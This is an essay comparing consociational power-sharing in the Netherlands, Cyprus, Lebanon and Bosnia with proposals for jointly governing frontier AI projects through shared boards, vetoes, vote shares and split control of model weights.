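# Consociational power sharing and the joint control of frontier AI projects

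## What consociational power sharing is and what a joint AI project is

Consociational power sharing is a way of governing a divided society in which the main groups rule together instead of alternating in office. Leaders of every large group sit in the government. Each group can block decisions that threaten it, gets a share of posts and public money roughly in line with its size, and runs some of its own affairs, such as schools. Political scientists call these groups segments. A segment may be a religious or language community, or an ideological camp with its own unions and newspapers. The Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Lebanon, Cyprus, Bosnia and Northern Ireland have all used versions of this arrangement, some for decades and some for only a few years.

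The underlying problem is one of control. Groups that distrust each other have to hold one powerful thing in common, the state with its army, police and treasury, and each fears that the others will take it. Elections do little to calm that fear where people vote by group. A party with an ethnic majority behind it, as Horowitz (2014) puts it, can dominate the minorities "seemingly in perpetuity". (Horowitz prefers a different cure, electoral rules that push politicians to seek votes outside their own group.)

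A similar fear appears in proposals for several states or companies to jointly build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought that its author calls work in progress, sets out one such plan. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. One of the plan's main requirements is that no single country ends up controlling the still more capable systems that might follow. It includes safeguards against the United States, the strongest partner, seizing the project's data centres once AGI exists.

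### Lijphart's argument and the Dutch case behind it

Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-born political scientist, gave the arrangement its modern name. His article *Consociational Democracy* (1969) starts from Gabriel Almond's 1956 classification of democracies, which implies that those with a fragmented political culture should be less stable. If religion, class and party all divide people along the same line, nobody has allies on the other side and each dispute worsens the others. Yet Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland had stable governments despite deep divisions.

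Lijphart argued that whether a society of hostile camps holds together depends on how its leaders behave. Leaders who compete for power pull the country apart, as he thought had happened in Weimar Germany and the French Fourth Republic. If they see the danger, they can hold it together by bargaining with each other directly, bypassing their followers. *Conflict Management in Plural Societies* (Butenschøn, 1985) quotes Lijphart's 1969 definition of consociational democracy as "government by elite cartel", meant to make a fragmented democracy stable. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), Lijphart turned this explanation into advice, telling the leaders of divided countries that they could choose such a system deliberately and must become "consociational engineers".

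His model case was his native country, the Netherlands. In the first half of the twentieth century, Dutch society consisted largely of Catholic, Calvinist and Socialist "pillars", with a looser Liberal grouping. A Catholic could read a Catholic newspaper, join a Catholic union and vote for the Catholic party. In 1917 the party leaders settled their two worst disputes in one package. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Why did the Netherlands adopt nationwide proportional representation?*, Catholics and Protestants obtained state funding for their schools, the Socialists won support for universal male suffrage, and the voting system became proportional. Government by accommodation then lasted half a century, until the pillars broke down. The Catholic party's share of the vote fell from 31.9 per cent in 1963 to 17.7 per cent in 1972.

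Other Dutch scholars doubt that the 1917 bargain rescued anything. Koole and Daalder (2002), in *The Consociational Democracy Model and The Netherlands*, point out that Lijphart took most of his data on the pillars from the 1950s and 1960s, decades after the bargain. The pillars had not fully formed by 1910, and public money for separate schools helped to build them, so the segmentation was as much a result of the settlement as its cause. If they are right, the Dutch case is evidence that leaders can cooperate before divisions between their groups have hardened, which is much easier than reconciling groups that already threaten each other.

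Lijphart also made a broader argument that did not rest on the Netherlands. *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (Lijphart, 1998) names eleven countries whose leaders chose power sharing between 1840 and 1994, among them Lebanon in 1943, Colombia in 1958 and Cyprus in 1960. Most chose it amid great tension or the threat of violence, and all except the South Africans did so without copying anyone. The economist Arthur Lewis reached the same design in 1965 by reasoning about what West Africa's new states needed, without citing any precedent. Lijphart concluded that power sharing is the rational choice for rivals who face civil strife. The list is limited evidence for this because it contains only countries that chose power sharing, so it doesn't show how often rivals under the same threat kept fighting. Several of the arrangements also later collapsed. The cases do establish that people who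 have never heard of the theory keep arriving at the same design.

### The four devices

The design has four parts, which *Consociationalism* (Knappskog, 2001) illustrates with examples from Belgium. Lijphart thought the most important part was the grand coalition, in which the leaders of all significant segments govern together. Austria and Switzerland built it into the national cabinet. The Dutch never had an all-party cabinet and also used other bodies, such as a Social and Economic Council in which groups outside the government had a voice.

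Under a mutual veto, any segment can block an important decision. The veto may be an informal understanding or a clause in the constitution, and it may cover everything or only a list of vital interests. Belgium has a mild form, in which three-quarters of the members of one language group in parliament can suspend a bill for a month and send it back to the government.

Under proportionality, segments receive seats, civil service posts and money according to their size. The clearest example is the Dutch adoption of proportional elections in 1917. A small segment sometimes receives more than its share, or even as much as a larger one, to give it extra protection. Knappskog also points out that yes-or-no questions have no proportional answer, a limit that matters a great deal for AI. Leaders can divide a budget sixty to forty, but they must either build a dam or not build it. They usually settle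 such questions with a package deal, in which one side wins on one question and the other side wins on another, as in the Dutch bargain over schools and suffrage.

Segmental autonomy lets each segment govern itself in matters that concern only that segment. Dutch Catholics and Protestants, for example, ran their own schools with public money. Where segments live in separate areas, federalism provides this autonomy by territory. Autonomy also reduces the number of disputes that segments must settle together, leaving fewer for the other three devices to handle.

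Any constitution that adopts these devices has to settle who counts as a segment. John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, two political scientists who defend power sharing, distinguish corporate from liberal rules. Corporate rules name the groups in advance and assign them posts, such as requiring the president to come from community A and the vice-president from community B. Under liberal rules, any party that wins enough votes gets its share of power, whatever group it represents. Corporate rules give each named group certainty, but the shares are very hard to change later because any group that stands to lose can veto the revision. Butenschøn reports a broader complaint, that consociational institutions freeze the divisions that existed when the leaders signed. Liberal rules adjust the shares at each election, but they leave a shrinking group without the guarantee that may have persuaded it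 to sign.

### The conditions that help

Lijphart never thought the devices would work everywhere. In 1977 he listed eight conditions that favour them, and in 1985 he revised the list to nine. On the later list, the devices are more likely to work when no segment has a majority, the population is small, and the segments are few, similar in size and roughly equal in wealth. It also helps if the segments live in separate areas, see the same outside threat, feel some loyalty to the society as a whole and have a tradition of compromise. Lijphart (2002), in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000*, gives most weight to the absence of a majority segment and rough economic equality.

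A segment with a majority can expect to win under ordinary voting, so it gives up more than the others by sharing power. With three or four segments, no one segment can easily dominate, and bargaining is still manageable. In a small country, the leaders know each other personally and have fewer foreign policy decisions to make.

The conditions are only loose predictors, since Lijphart held that power sharing can succeed without them and fail with them. This also makes the list difficult to refute. Knappskog notes that on the 1985 list Belgium, which Lijphart regarded as the model consociation, scores no better than South Africa did under apartheid. Lijphart took the comparison as a reason for hope about South Africa, but it could equally be a reason for pessimism about Belgium.

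### Stability and paralysis

Whether power sharing "works" depends on what it is meant to achieve. Butenschøn found writers on the subject using "stability" to mean legitimacy, long-lived governments, constitutional continuity, effective decisions and the absence of violence. Three of these need separate names: survival, absence of violence and capacity to decide. Survival means that the arrangement stays in force, with no party leaving it or taking it over. Capacity to decide means that the joint body can settle the questions before it while the answers still matter, and paralysis means that the arrangement survives without this capacity.

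These three outcomes do not always occur together. Northern Ireland's joint government collapsed in 2017 and returned only in early 2020, yet large-scale violence did not resume. Iraq's 2005 constitution has stayed in force through a Sunni-Shiite civil war, the rise of Islamic State and a Kurdish vote for independence. McEvoy and Aboultaif, in *Power-Sharing Challenges*, trace much of Iraq's trouble to how the deal was made. Sunni parties boycotted the January 2005 election and won 17 of 275 seats, and the committee that began drafting the constitution had two Sunni members out of 55. More joined in July, but Shiite and Kurdish leaders finished the text largely without them. There are many other possible explanations in a war-torn country, so this one case cannot prove that the drafting process was to blame. But it is a reason to ask whether every party accepted an arrangement before blaming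 the voting rules for its failures.

Survival and peace also don't prove that the groups in a divided society share power. Ian Lustick argued in 1979 that some divided societies stay calm because one group controls the rest, and Lijphart later accepted this. Northern Ireland was largely peaceful for four decades under the rule of its Protestant majority, until violence broke out in the late 1960s.

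Critics have long said that coalitions and vetoes make governments slow to decide. In response, Lijphart compared growth, inflation, unemployment and public order in majority-rule democracies and consensus democracies, a broader category that includes most of the classic power-sharing states, and found no significant difference overall. This is decent evidence about outcomes that build up over years, but it has little bearing on a decision that must be made within days.

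Much then depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the parties fail to agree. In most states the existing law stays in force and officials keep working. Some constitutions add a deadlock-breaking rule, such as an arbitrator or a fallback vote.

### What a joint AI project would have to decide

A joint AI project is an effort to develop frontier AI in which more than one state or company controls the main decisions. Its members are the states or companies with a formal share in that control. No such project exists at the frontier, so any list of its main decisions has to come from proposals.

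The first thing to control is training, because someone must approve the very large computation that produces a frontier model, pay for it and be able to stop it. Under Forethought's draft treaty, member countries would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-led project, proposes that a board concentrate on training the largest model and using it inside the project, since many small experimental runs will be under way at any time. The board could order a halt but would not decide how to use AI strategically, including whether to negotiate with adversaries during a pause. The paper acknowledges, however, that safety and strategy cannot be sharply separated. This is a serious problem for a project with several member states, because one government may see a halt as caution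 while another sees it as giving up a lead.

Members must also agree on the values that developers train the model to follow. Developers usually set these out in a document called a model specification. Forethought would use this document to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The choice of values may be the hardest decision to check afterwards, because a hidden loyalty might not show in ordinary use.

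When to deploy a finished model, first inside the project and then outside it, is a separate choice. Proportionality cannot settle these yes-or-no questions, and what happens when members disagree depends on how the rule is worded. A model stays unused if members must consent to deploy it, but it stays in use if they must consent to withdraw it.

A joint project must also decide who has access to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies, predicts that members will want their own copies, partly because running the model at several sites is more efficient. It also calls for security good enough to resist state espionage, which each additional copy makes harder to achieve. If the technology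 allows, Forethought would instead encrypt the weights, divide them among the founding members and require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

The last large question is who gets the gains. Forethought would distribute profits in proportion to investment and reserve a portion for non-member countries that refrain from training their own frontier models. The allied-partnership paper sets out a moral case for sharing more widely, on the grounds that everyone bears some of the risk, but notes that many international agreements look more like deals in which each side gives something in return for what it gets. Forethought's list of major decisions also includes choosing the company that does the work, excluding would-be members and amending the treaty.

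### Matching the devices to such a project

Each of Lijphart's devices has a recognisable counterpart among these proposals.

| Device | In a divided state | In a joint AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Grand coalition | Leaders of all main segments hold executive office together | All members have seats on the board that approves the largest training runs and deployment |
| Mutual veto | A segment can block decisions that touch its vital interests | Listed major decisions need more than a simple majority; no member can decrypt the weights alone |
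| Proportionality | Seats, posts and public money follow population or votes | Votes and profits follow investment |
| Segmental autonomy | Each segment runs its own schools, courts or region | Each member trains smaller models, and uses the shared one at home, without the others' consent |

Forethought based its model on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, not on power-sharing constitutions, and no published work seems to compare those constitutions with joint AI projects in full. The table is an analogy, and it has to be tested against the record of actual power-sharing governments.

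The bottom row already looks doubtful, because autonomy in an AI project can threaten the other partners in a way that it would not in a divided state. A Catholic school in Utrecht posed no danger to Protestants, but a member that runs the shared model on its own territory might alter it or use it to build a better one for itself.

The members also differ from segments in that most of them are already states, which have their own armies and could leave the project. The philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1975 that consociation suits groups deciding how to run their common country, but not groups deciding whether to have one at all, since one side may not want any solution within the existing borders. States in an AI project could likewise reconsider every year whether to have a joint project at all.

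Judged by Lijphart's favourable conditions, the project's prospects are mixed. The founding members in Forethought's proposal would include the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secret intelligence and so have something like a tradition of accommodation. A common rival could be the outside threat. But the project would fail both of the conditions that Lijphart weighted most heavily, because the United States would have a majority, with 52 per cent of the votes, and the partners would be very unequal. The other countries would join largely because they would otherwise have no say over AGI. That is a strong motive, but a government that signs for that reason may accept the terms no more willingly than Iraq's Sunni parties accepted theirs.

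## Cyprus and Lebanon: fixed shares of power

Cyprus became independent in August 1960 with a constitution that used all four of Lijphart's devices, and its joint government broke down in a little over three years. Lebanon's leaders agreed to share power in 1943. The country later went through a fifteen-year civil war, and a revised version of the agreement still governs it. In both countries the founders fixed each community's share of power as a number and left no easy way to change it.

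### The Cypriot settlement of 1960

The 1960 census counted 442,521 Greek Cypriots and 104,350 Turkish Cypriots, about 77 and 18 per cent of the population. Plaza (1965) explains in *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* that the Greek Cypriots who took up arms against British rule in 1955 were fighting more for union with Greece, known as *enosis*, than for independence. Turkish Cypriot leaders came to insist that their community had an equal right to join Turkey, which meant partitioning the island. Greece and Turkey agreed on a compromise at Zurich in February 1959. Cyprus would be a separate republic, both union and partition would be illegal, and Turkish Cypriots would have a guaranteed place in every part of the state.

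The *Cyprus Constitution* set numerical shares of power for each community. Greek Cypriots elected the president and Turkish Cypriots elected the vice-president, and these two leaders each chose the ministers from their own community.

| | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 1960 | about 77% | about 18% |
| Cabinet | 7 ministers | 3 ministers |
| House of Representatives | 35 seats | 15 seats |
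| Civil service | 70% | 30% |
| Police and gendarmerie | 70% | 30% |
| Army of 2,000 | 60% | 40% |

Turkish Cypriots thus had well over their proportional share everywhere, and more than twice their share in the army. The division of seats in the House was to be "independent of any statistical data", so no later census could change it.

The quotas alone would have left Turkish Cypriots outvoted in every body, so the constitution added two kinds of veto. The president and the vice-president could each block any law or cabinet decision on foreign affairs, defence or security, with four days to veto a cabinet decision and fifteen to veto a law. On most other subjects they could only send a measure back to the cabinet or the House for reconsideration. The president seldom had reason to oppose a cabinet with a Greek Cypriot majority, so the veto mainly protected Turkish Cypriots.

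The other veto was in the House, which passed ordinary laws by simple majority but needed separate majorities of its Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members for tax laws, laws on municipalities and changes to the electoral law. With everyone present, eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax bill that the other 42 members supported.

Nobody could lawfully amend the "basic articles", even if both communities wanted the change. These articles came from the Zurich agreement and included the vetoes, the separate majorities and the main quotas. Under a Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to uphold them, and each reserved the right to act alone if the three could not agree on joint action.

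The drafters provided a way to resolve some deadlocks. When the Public Service Commission, which filled government jobs, could not agree on which community should get a post, the Supreme Constitutional Court decided. The court had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral foreign president. The drafters provided nothing similar for a tax bill that failed to win both majorities. Plaza observed that the court could settle questions of interpretation but not political differences, and whether to pass a tax law is a political question.

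### How a veto on taxes became a weapon

The first serious quarrel was over civil service jobs. By the spring of 1961 Turkish Cypriots were complaining that the government was not filling posts in the ratio of 70 to 30. Greek Cypriots thought the ratio was unfair because it gave 30 per cent of the posts to less than a fifth of the population. The Turkish Cypriot members could not use a veto to make the government hire anyone, but they did have a veto over taxes.

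That veto was unusually strong because the constitution kept colonial tax laws in force only until the end of 1960, whereas in most states the old tax law would have remained in force. After that, the state would have no lawful tax unless the House approved one with both majorities. The Turkish Cypriot members refused to support an extension. According to *The Constitution*, published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, an interested party, they were still refusing in December 1961, in protest at the government's failure to implement the constitution.

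Archbishop Makarios, the president, replied that the right to a separate vote on taxes did not include using it to press unrelated demands. He ordered officials to keep collecting under the old law. In February 1963 the Supreme Constitutional Court ruled that the law had lapsed and that there was no legal way to assess or collect the tax. Each community also had its own elected chamber, which ran its schools and religious affairs and could tax its members. This segmental autonomy may have made the deadlock easier to bear, since each side could fund its own institutions while the common treasury lost revenue.

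The Turkish Cypriots had secured their most generous quota, 40 per cent, in the army, but the two sides disagreed over how to organise it. The cabinet voted for a force in which Greek and Turkish Cypriots would serve together in every unit. Fazıl Küçük, the vice-president, would accept mixed battalions but wanted separate companies within them, and he vetoed the plan on 20 October 1961. Country Studies' *Cyprus 1963 Constitutional Breakdown* describes this as the only time he used his veto. Makarios then said that the country could not afford an army anyway. The default outcome was no army, which suited the majority well enough.

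### The municipalities and the thirteen amendments

The third dispute was over town councils, and this time the obstruction came mainly from the Greek Cypriots. The constitution required separate Turkish Cypriot municipalities in the five largest towns. The president and vice-president were supposed to review this separation within four years, but the requirement was a basic article, so it is hard to see what a review could have changed. The Greek Cypriot majority in the House would not set up the municipalities, and the two leaders could not agree on their boundaries.

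At the start of 1963 the cabinet tried to bypass the article by declaring the towns "improvement areas" under a colonial statute and putting appointed boards in charge. The Turkish Communal Chamber passed its own municipal law. On 25 April the court struck down both measures. Until then it had given over a hundred judgments without a published dissent, partly because its president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, had persuaded his colleagues that a dissent from the Greek or Turkish Cypriot judge would inflame the communities. This time the Greek Cypriot judge dissented in one case and the Turkish Cypriot judge in the other. Makarios had said publicly that he would not obey a ruling in favour of separate municipalities. Forsthoff's resignation took effect in July, and the republic had no neutral judge until December.

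On 30 November 1963, by Plaza's dating, Makarios published thirteen proposed amendments. They would have abolished both leaders' vetoes and the separate majorities, unified the municipalities and the courts, and let the Public Service Commission decide everything by simple majority. The quotas for the civil service, the police and the army would have fallen over time to match the population, which Makarios put at 81.14 per cent Greek and 18.86 per cent Turkish. A few amendments were harmless or even helpful to the minority, such as letting the vice-president stand in for an absent president. Together, however, the amendments would have left the Turkish Cypriots with guaranteed seats but almost no power to block decisions.

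The Turkish government rejected the amendments, as did the Turkish Cypriot leaders, who maintained that the republic rested on two communities, not on a majority and a minority. They said the constitution had never obstructed anyone, and they blamed the trouble on Greek Cypriots who would not carry it out.

Fighting began in Nicosia on 21 December, after Greek Cypriot policemen stopped some Turkish Cypriots to check their papers and a crowd gathered. It spread across the island within days. The conflict of 1963–64 killed roughly 350 Turkish Cypriots and 200 Greek Cypriots. Turkish Cypriot ministers, members of the House and civil servants stopped going to work on the other side of the line that now divided the capital. Whether they withdrew or were driven out is still disputed, and Plaza thought the barricades would have kept them away regardless of their politics.

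The Greek Cypriot officials who remained kept governing. By early 1965, Plaza reported, they had passed a tax system, introduced conscription, created a national guard and unified the municipalities, all without the Turkish Cypriot votes that the constitution required. The joint government had been deadlocked on each of these issues. The vetoes had constrained the Greek Cypriot majority only as long as it was willing to respect them. Turkey invaded in 1974, and the island has been divided ever since.

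### Whether the leaders ever accepted the settlement

A rival explanation is that the parties, rather than their voting rules, were to blame. Papastylianos (2026), in *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963*, argues that the key provisions on municipalities, the army and separate majorities were ineffective from the start because they required cooperation, which mistrust prevented. He attributes this partly to how the settlement was reached. The Greek and Turkish foreign ministers negotiated its terms in secret, with no Cypriots present. Makarios and Küçük approved the terms afterwards, and the commission that wrote the full constitution, which included members of both communities, had to follow the Zurich points exactly.

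He also thinks Cyprus's small size did harm. Politics was personal, there were few organised parties, and the electoral system allowed a single list to win all of a community's seats. As a result, neither community produced a serious faction with a reason to deal with the other side. The leaders knew each other, but this was not enough, although Lijphart had expected a small population to help.

The evidence about the local leaders is strong. In January 1962, before the tax ruling and the fight over improvement areas, Makarios said that the agreements gave Turkish Cypriots more than was just, and that he felt obliged to disregard or revise the provisions that obstructed the state. In 1963 a secret Greek Cypriot organisation drew up what became known as the Akritas plan, which proposed weakening the Turkish Cypriots' position in the government and then uniting with Greece. Greek Cypriots have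 described it as defensive. By January 1964 Turkish Cypriot representatives had returned to the idea of physically separating the communities, although people were being killed by then.

Some facts fit this explanation less well. In the election of December 1959, Makarios won about two-thirds of the Greek Cypriot vote, and his party promised to implement the agreements. The court ruled unanimously in many real disputes between the communities. A vice-president who wanted to wreck the state would presumably have used his veto more than once.

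There is much less evidence that the guarantor states never accepted the settlement. Greece and Turkey designed it, and Turkey was defending it when it rejected the thirteen amendments. Their influence was probably more indirect. Greece had 950 soldiers on the island and Turkey had 650, so each community had a protector and could hope for something better than a compromise with the other. Once the fighting started, troops from both contingents were drawn into it.

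Mistrust explains the quarrel over jobs, but that quarrel could shut off the state's taxes only because of a particular rule. Had the old tax law stayed in force until the House replaced it, the Turkish Cypriots would have lost their strongest means of pressure and the treasury would have kept its income. Because of the municipalities, though, I would not infer that the republic would have survived.

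 No voting rule helps when a majority refuses to carry out a clause that it finds intolerable and cannot legally change.

### Lebanon's ratio and the missing census

Lebanon's founders had more say in their power-sharing agreement than Cyprus's did. The National Pact of 1943 was an unwritten agreement between Bechara El Khoury, a Maronite Christian, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni Muslim, who became the first president and prime minister of the independent state. The president would be a Maronite and the prime minister a Sunni, and it soon became a firm convention that the speaker of parliament would be a Shiite. Christians would hold six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims and Druze. Every parliament until the end of the civil war therefore had a number of seats divisible by eleven, from 55 in 1943 to 99 after 1960.

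The ratio rested on the 1932 census, which found a narrow Christian majority. Lebanon has not held an official census since. The drafters of Cyprus's constitution had specified that statistics would not affect the shares, and Lebanese leaders achieved much the same result by not holding another census. Christians emigrated in large numbers, while Muslim families, especially Shiite ones, had more children. By the early 1970s few people doubted that Muslims were the majority, but there was no official figure to prove it.

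Muslim leaders wanted a larger share, and Maronite leaders feared that any concession would lead to another. Civil war broke out in 1975. The ratio was only one of its causes, and armed Palestinian groups, Syria and Israel all played a large part. To settle the war, the surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met at Taif in Saudi Arabia in October 1989 and agreed to split the seats equally between Christians and Muslims.

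After fifteen years of war, the Taif agreement reduced the Christian share of seats only from 54.5 per cent to 50. It made a larger change by transferring most executive power from the Maronite president to the cabinet as a whole. The new ratio was as fixed as the old one and no more based on a count of the population. The deputies envisaged a parliament without sectarian seats, and the amended constitution provides for a national committee to plan the transition, but no government has carried this out.

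### The blocking third and the empty presidency

Lebanon's amended constitution gave the cabinet a voting rule that mattered more than any group's quota of seats. Ministers are supposed to decide by consensus and to vote if they cannot. Decisions on basic matters, including war and peace, treaties, the budget and the electoral law, need the support of two-thirds of the ministers. The cabinet can meet only if two-thirds of them are present, and it falls if more than a third resign. A bloc with just over a third of the posts, which Lebanese politicians call the blocking third, can therefore stop the main decisions, prevent meetings or bring the government down.

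Hezbollah, the Shiite party with its own armed force, and its allies demanded such a share from late 2006. The government refused, and a long standoff followed. In May 2008 the cabinet moved against Hezbollah's private telephone network, and the party's fighters and their allies seized much of west Beirut. Within two weeks the factions reached a deal in Doha, Qatar, that gave the opposition 11 of 30 ministers. Ten would not have been enough, because the other 20 would still have made up two-thirds of the cabinet.

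The next government, formed in 2009, gave the opposition only ten ministers. In January 2011 those ten resigned together with one of the president's nominees, and the government fell. Shiites had, and still have, 27 of the 128 seats in parliament, the same number as Sunnis. The main Shiite parties had gained a veto over the state without any change in their community's official share.

The presidency has a different weakness, which is that a minority of parliament can keep it vacant. The office is reserved for a Maronite, but members of parliament from all communities vote on which Maronite will hold it. Lebanese practice requires two-thirds of parliament to be present for the election, so 43 absent members out of 128 can prevent one. From May 2014 to October 2016, Hezbollah and its Christian ally Michel Aoun kept their members away until there was a majority for Aoun. The post was vacant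 again from the end of his term in October 2022 until January 2025.

While there is no president, the cabinet exercises the president's powers. This keeps the state running at a low level and makes it easier for whoever is blocking the vote to wait. For most of the second vacancy, the cabinet was only a caretaker with limited powers, and the country was in a financial collapse that had begun in 2019. After a war with Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, parliament ended the vacancy by electing the army commander, Joseph Aoun (no relation to Michel), under the same rules that had applied in the failed votes.

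Aoun was still president in late November 2026, when he was discussing what force might replace the UN peacekeepers in the south, according to Naharnet's *Aoun says tripartite negotiations currently on hold due to Israeli elections* (2026). Nawaf Salam's government was also still in office. In September it had postponed a reshuffle planned before the latest war, and Libnanews' *Le remaniement ministériel sort de l’agenda* (2026) attributed the delay to the risk of upsetting the balance during negotiations. The equal split of 1989 remains the rule, but the parliamentary elections were less certain. Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026) described ten competing proposals on the electoral law in early October and a possible further postponement. There was also talk of extending parliament's term to 2030, though Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or agreement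 to do so.

### Fixed shares and a moving balance

A fixed share reflects how strong each party was when it signed. The Turkish Cypriots' 30 per cent was hard to justify by population, but it reflected Turkey's bargaining power in 1959, when Turkey could threaten to win British support for partition if the talks failed. Independence greatly weakened that threat, and the Greek Cypriots now ran most of a state whose rules they thought unjust. In Lebanon the balance of power shifted more slowly, through births, emigration and later the growth of Hezbollah's army.

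If the balance of strength between the parties changes while their shares of power stay fixed, the stronger party will want the shares revised, but the party that has lost strength can refuse. In Cyprus, revising the basic articles of the constitution would have been unlawful even if both communities had agreed to it. Lebanese leaders could have changed the ratio at any time, but only with the consent of those who would lose by it. Both countries therefore made their revisions outside the rules. Greek Cypriots imposed theirs after the fighting of 1963, and Lebanon's two main revisions, at Taif and Doha, both followed armed conflict.

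Two cases can't show that this always happens, and in Lebanon it took a long time. The six-to-five ratio lasted 32 years before the civil war, with one serious outbreak of fighting in 1958, even though it had probably stopped matching the population well before the war. A joint AI project that tied votes to its founders' first investments might not have that long, because the members' relative strength in AI could change within a few years.

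## Bosnia and Herzegovina: many vetoes and a foreign arbiter

The 1995 peace agreement in Bosnia and Herzegovina gave the country's three main groups more ways to block each other than the two communities in Cyprus ever had. In 1997, foreign governments gave a foreign diplomat known as the High Representative the power to settle political deadlocks, which nobody in Cyprus had. The High Representative still has this power and can impose laws and dismiss elected officials.

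### Three peoples and two entities

The war of 1992–95 killed about 100,000 people. American mediators ended it with an agreement reached at Dayton, Ohio, and one of its annexes became the country's constitution. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs, so they had almost as little direct say in the terms as the Cypriots had at Zurich.

The constitution names three "constituent peoples". In the 2013 census about half of the population were Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim, 31 per cent were Serbs and 15 per cent were Croats. Most powers belong to two self-governing "entities": the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the Federation, which is mainly Bosniak and Croat and has ten cantons. *Hostage state*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes how little this left for the central government, which in the first years after the war had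 no revenue of its own and relied on monthly transfers from the entities.

The presidency has three members. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The members are supposed to agree, but two can outvote the third. The third can then declare the decision destructive of a vital interest of his or her entity. A Serb member's objection goes to the assembly of Republika Srpska, a Bosniak's to the Bosniak delegates in the Federation's parliament, and a Croat's to the Croat delegates there. The decision lapses if two-thirds of the assembly or delegates concerned support the objection.

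### How a bill passes or dies

A bill must pass both houses of the state parliament in the same wording. The House of Representatives has 42 members, 28 elected in the Federation and 14 in Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates, whom the entities' parliaments choose.

In each house, a bill needs a simple majority that includes at least a third of the members from each entity, a rule called entity voting. If a bill has a majority but falls short in one entity, the chair and two deputy chairs, one from each people, have three days to agree. If they do, the bill passes that house without another vote. If they don't, the house votes again, and a simple majority is then enough unless two-thirds of the members from either entity vote against the bill.

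| | House of Representatives | House of Peoples |
|---|---|---|
| Members from Republika Srpska | 14 | 5 |
| Votes needed from them in the first round | 5 | 2 |
| Votes against from them that kill a bill in the second | 10 | 4 |
| Members from the Federation | 28 | 10 |
| Votes needed from them in the first round | 10 | 4 |
| Votes against from them that kill a bill in the second | 19 | 7 |

Two bills from 2021, both needed for the urgent purchase of Covid-19 vaccines, show how the procedure works. *The Dayton Concept of Performing Legislative and Other Functions*, a severe critique of the system by the Bosnian law professor Begić, gives the votes. The House of Representatives passed both bills on 25 February with 30 votes and no opposition. In the House of Peoples on 2 March, nine delegates from the Federation voted in favour, four from Republika Srpska voted against and one delegate abstained.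 The bills had a clear majority but no support from Republika Srpska, so they went to a second round. The result was the same on 8 April and both bills failed, though they would have passed if one of the four opponents had abstained.

A separate "vital national interest" veto exists only in the House of Peoples. Any three of a people's five delegates can declare a bill destructive of their people's vital interest, and the bill then needs a majority among the delegates of each people. If another people's delegates object to the declaration, a commission of three has five days to resolve the matter, and if it fails, the Constitutional Court takes the case. The constitution doesn't define a vital interest, so the judges have had to decide what counts as one.

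### Why ordinary voting blocked more than the veto

*Of veto players and entity-voting* (Bahtić-Kunrath, 2011) analysed the minutes of nearly every parliamentary session from 2006 to 2010 and found that the House of Representatives adopted 204 laws and rejected 97 bills. Members from Republika Srpska caused 50 of the rejections through entity voting, and members from the Federation caused eight. The other 39 bills failed to win a majority. In the House of Peoples, delegates from Republika Srpska caused 19 of 31 rejections.

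Bahtić-Kunrath notes that delegates used the vital-interest veto only once over the same period. In May 2008 the Bosniak delegates invoked it against a non-binding resolution in favour of a Croat public broadcaster, and the Constitutional Court ruled that the resolution did not violate their vital interest.

The first decade after the war had followed the same pattern. The Bosnian jurist Kasim Trnka and his colleagues counted 269 rejected bills, 156 of which were stopped by entity voting. They counted only four uses of the vital-interest veto. According to Begić, 136 of the 156 bills lacked support from Republika Srpska and 20 lacked support from the Federation.

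Entity voting is the easier veto to use because members can withhold their votes without giving reasons, and no court reviews the result. A delegate who declares a vital interest must expect to go before a commission and then a court, and may lose in public. Parliament also calculates the required third from all of an entity's members, including those who are absent, so staying away in the first round has the same effect as voting no. By the time Begić wrote, Serb delegates in the state parliament had neither needed nor invoked the vital-interest veto.

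The Croats' position supports this explanation. They share an entity with the more numerous Bosniaks and held only seven seats in the House of Representatives, according to a complaint that reached the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2009. The other 21 members from the Federation can supply the ten votes that a bill needs without them. The Federation's own parliament also has a vital-interest veto, which the Croats did use. According to *Don't believe the Hype*, by the European Stability Initiative, a think tank, delegates invoked that veto 14 times between 1994 and 2013, 11 of them at the Croats' request.

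These counts do not measure the damage, because Bahtić-Kunrath had no objective way to separate important domestic laws from trivial ones. She did find that many of the blocked bills concerned Bosnia's preparations for joining the European Union. The counts also leave out bills that nobody introduced because they were sure to fail.

The figures also don't prove that Serb members abused the rule. Without it, the 28 members from the Federation could outvote the 14 from Republika Srpska on everything. Milorad Dodik, then prime minister of Republika Srpska, said in 2008 that his side would never agree to give the rule up. Begić argues that the 55 bills blocked by entity voting between December 2018 and mid-2021 had nothing to do with the rights of any people or entity. Serb politicians who see any new task for the central state as a loss for their entity would dispute that, and the rule doesn't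 require anyone to decide whether a bill affects such rights.

The default outcome also favours whoever wants a weak central government. When a state bill fails, Republika Srpska keeps running its own police, schools and hospitals, so deadlock hurts its leaders less than it hurts politicians who want a stronger state. Entity voting is powerful because the old arrangements continue, unlike the tax veto in Cyprus, which was powerful because the old law had lapsed.

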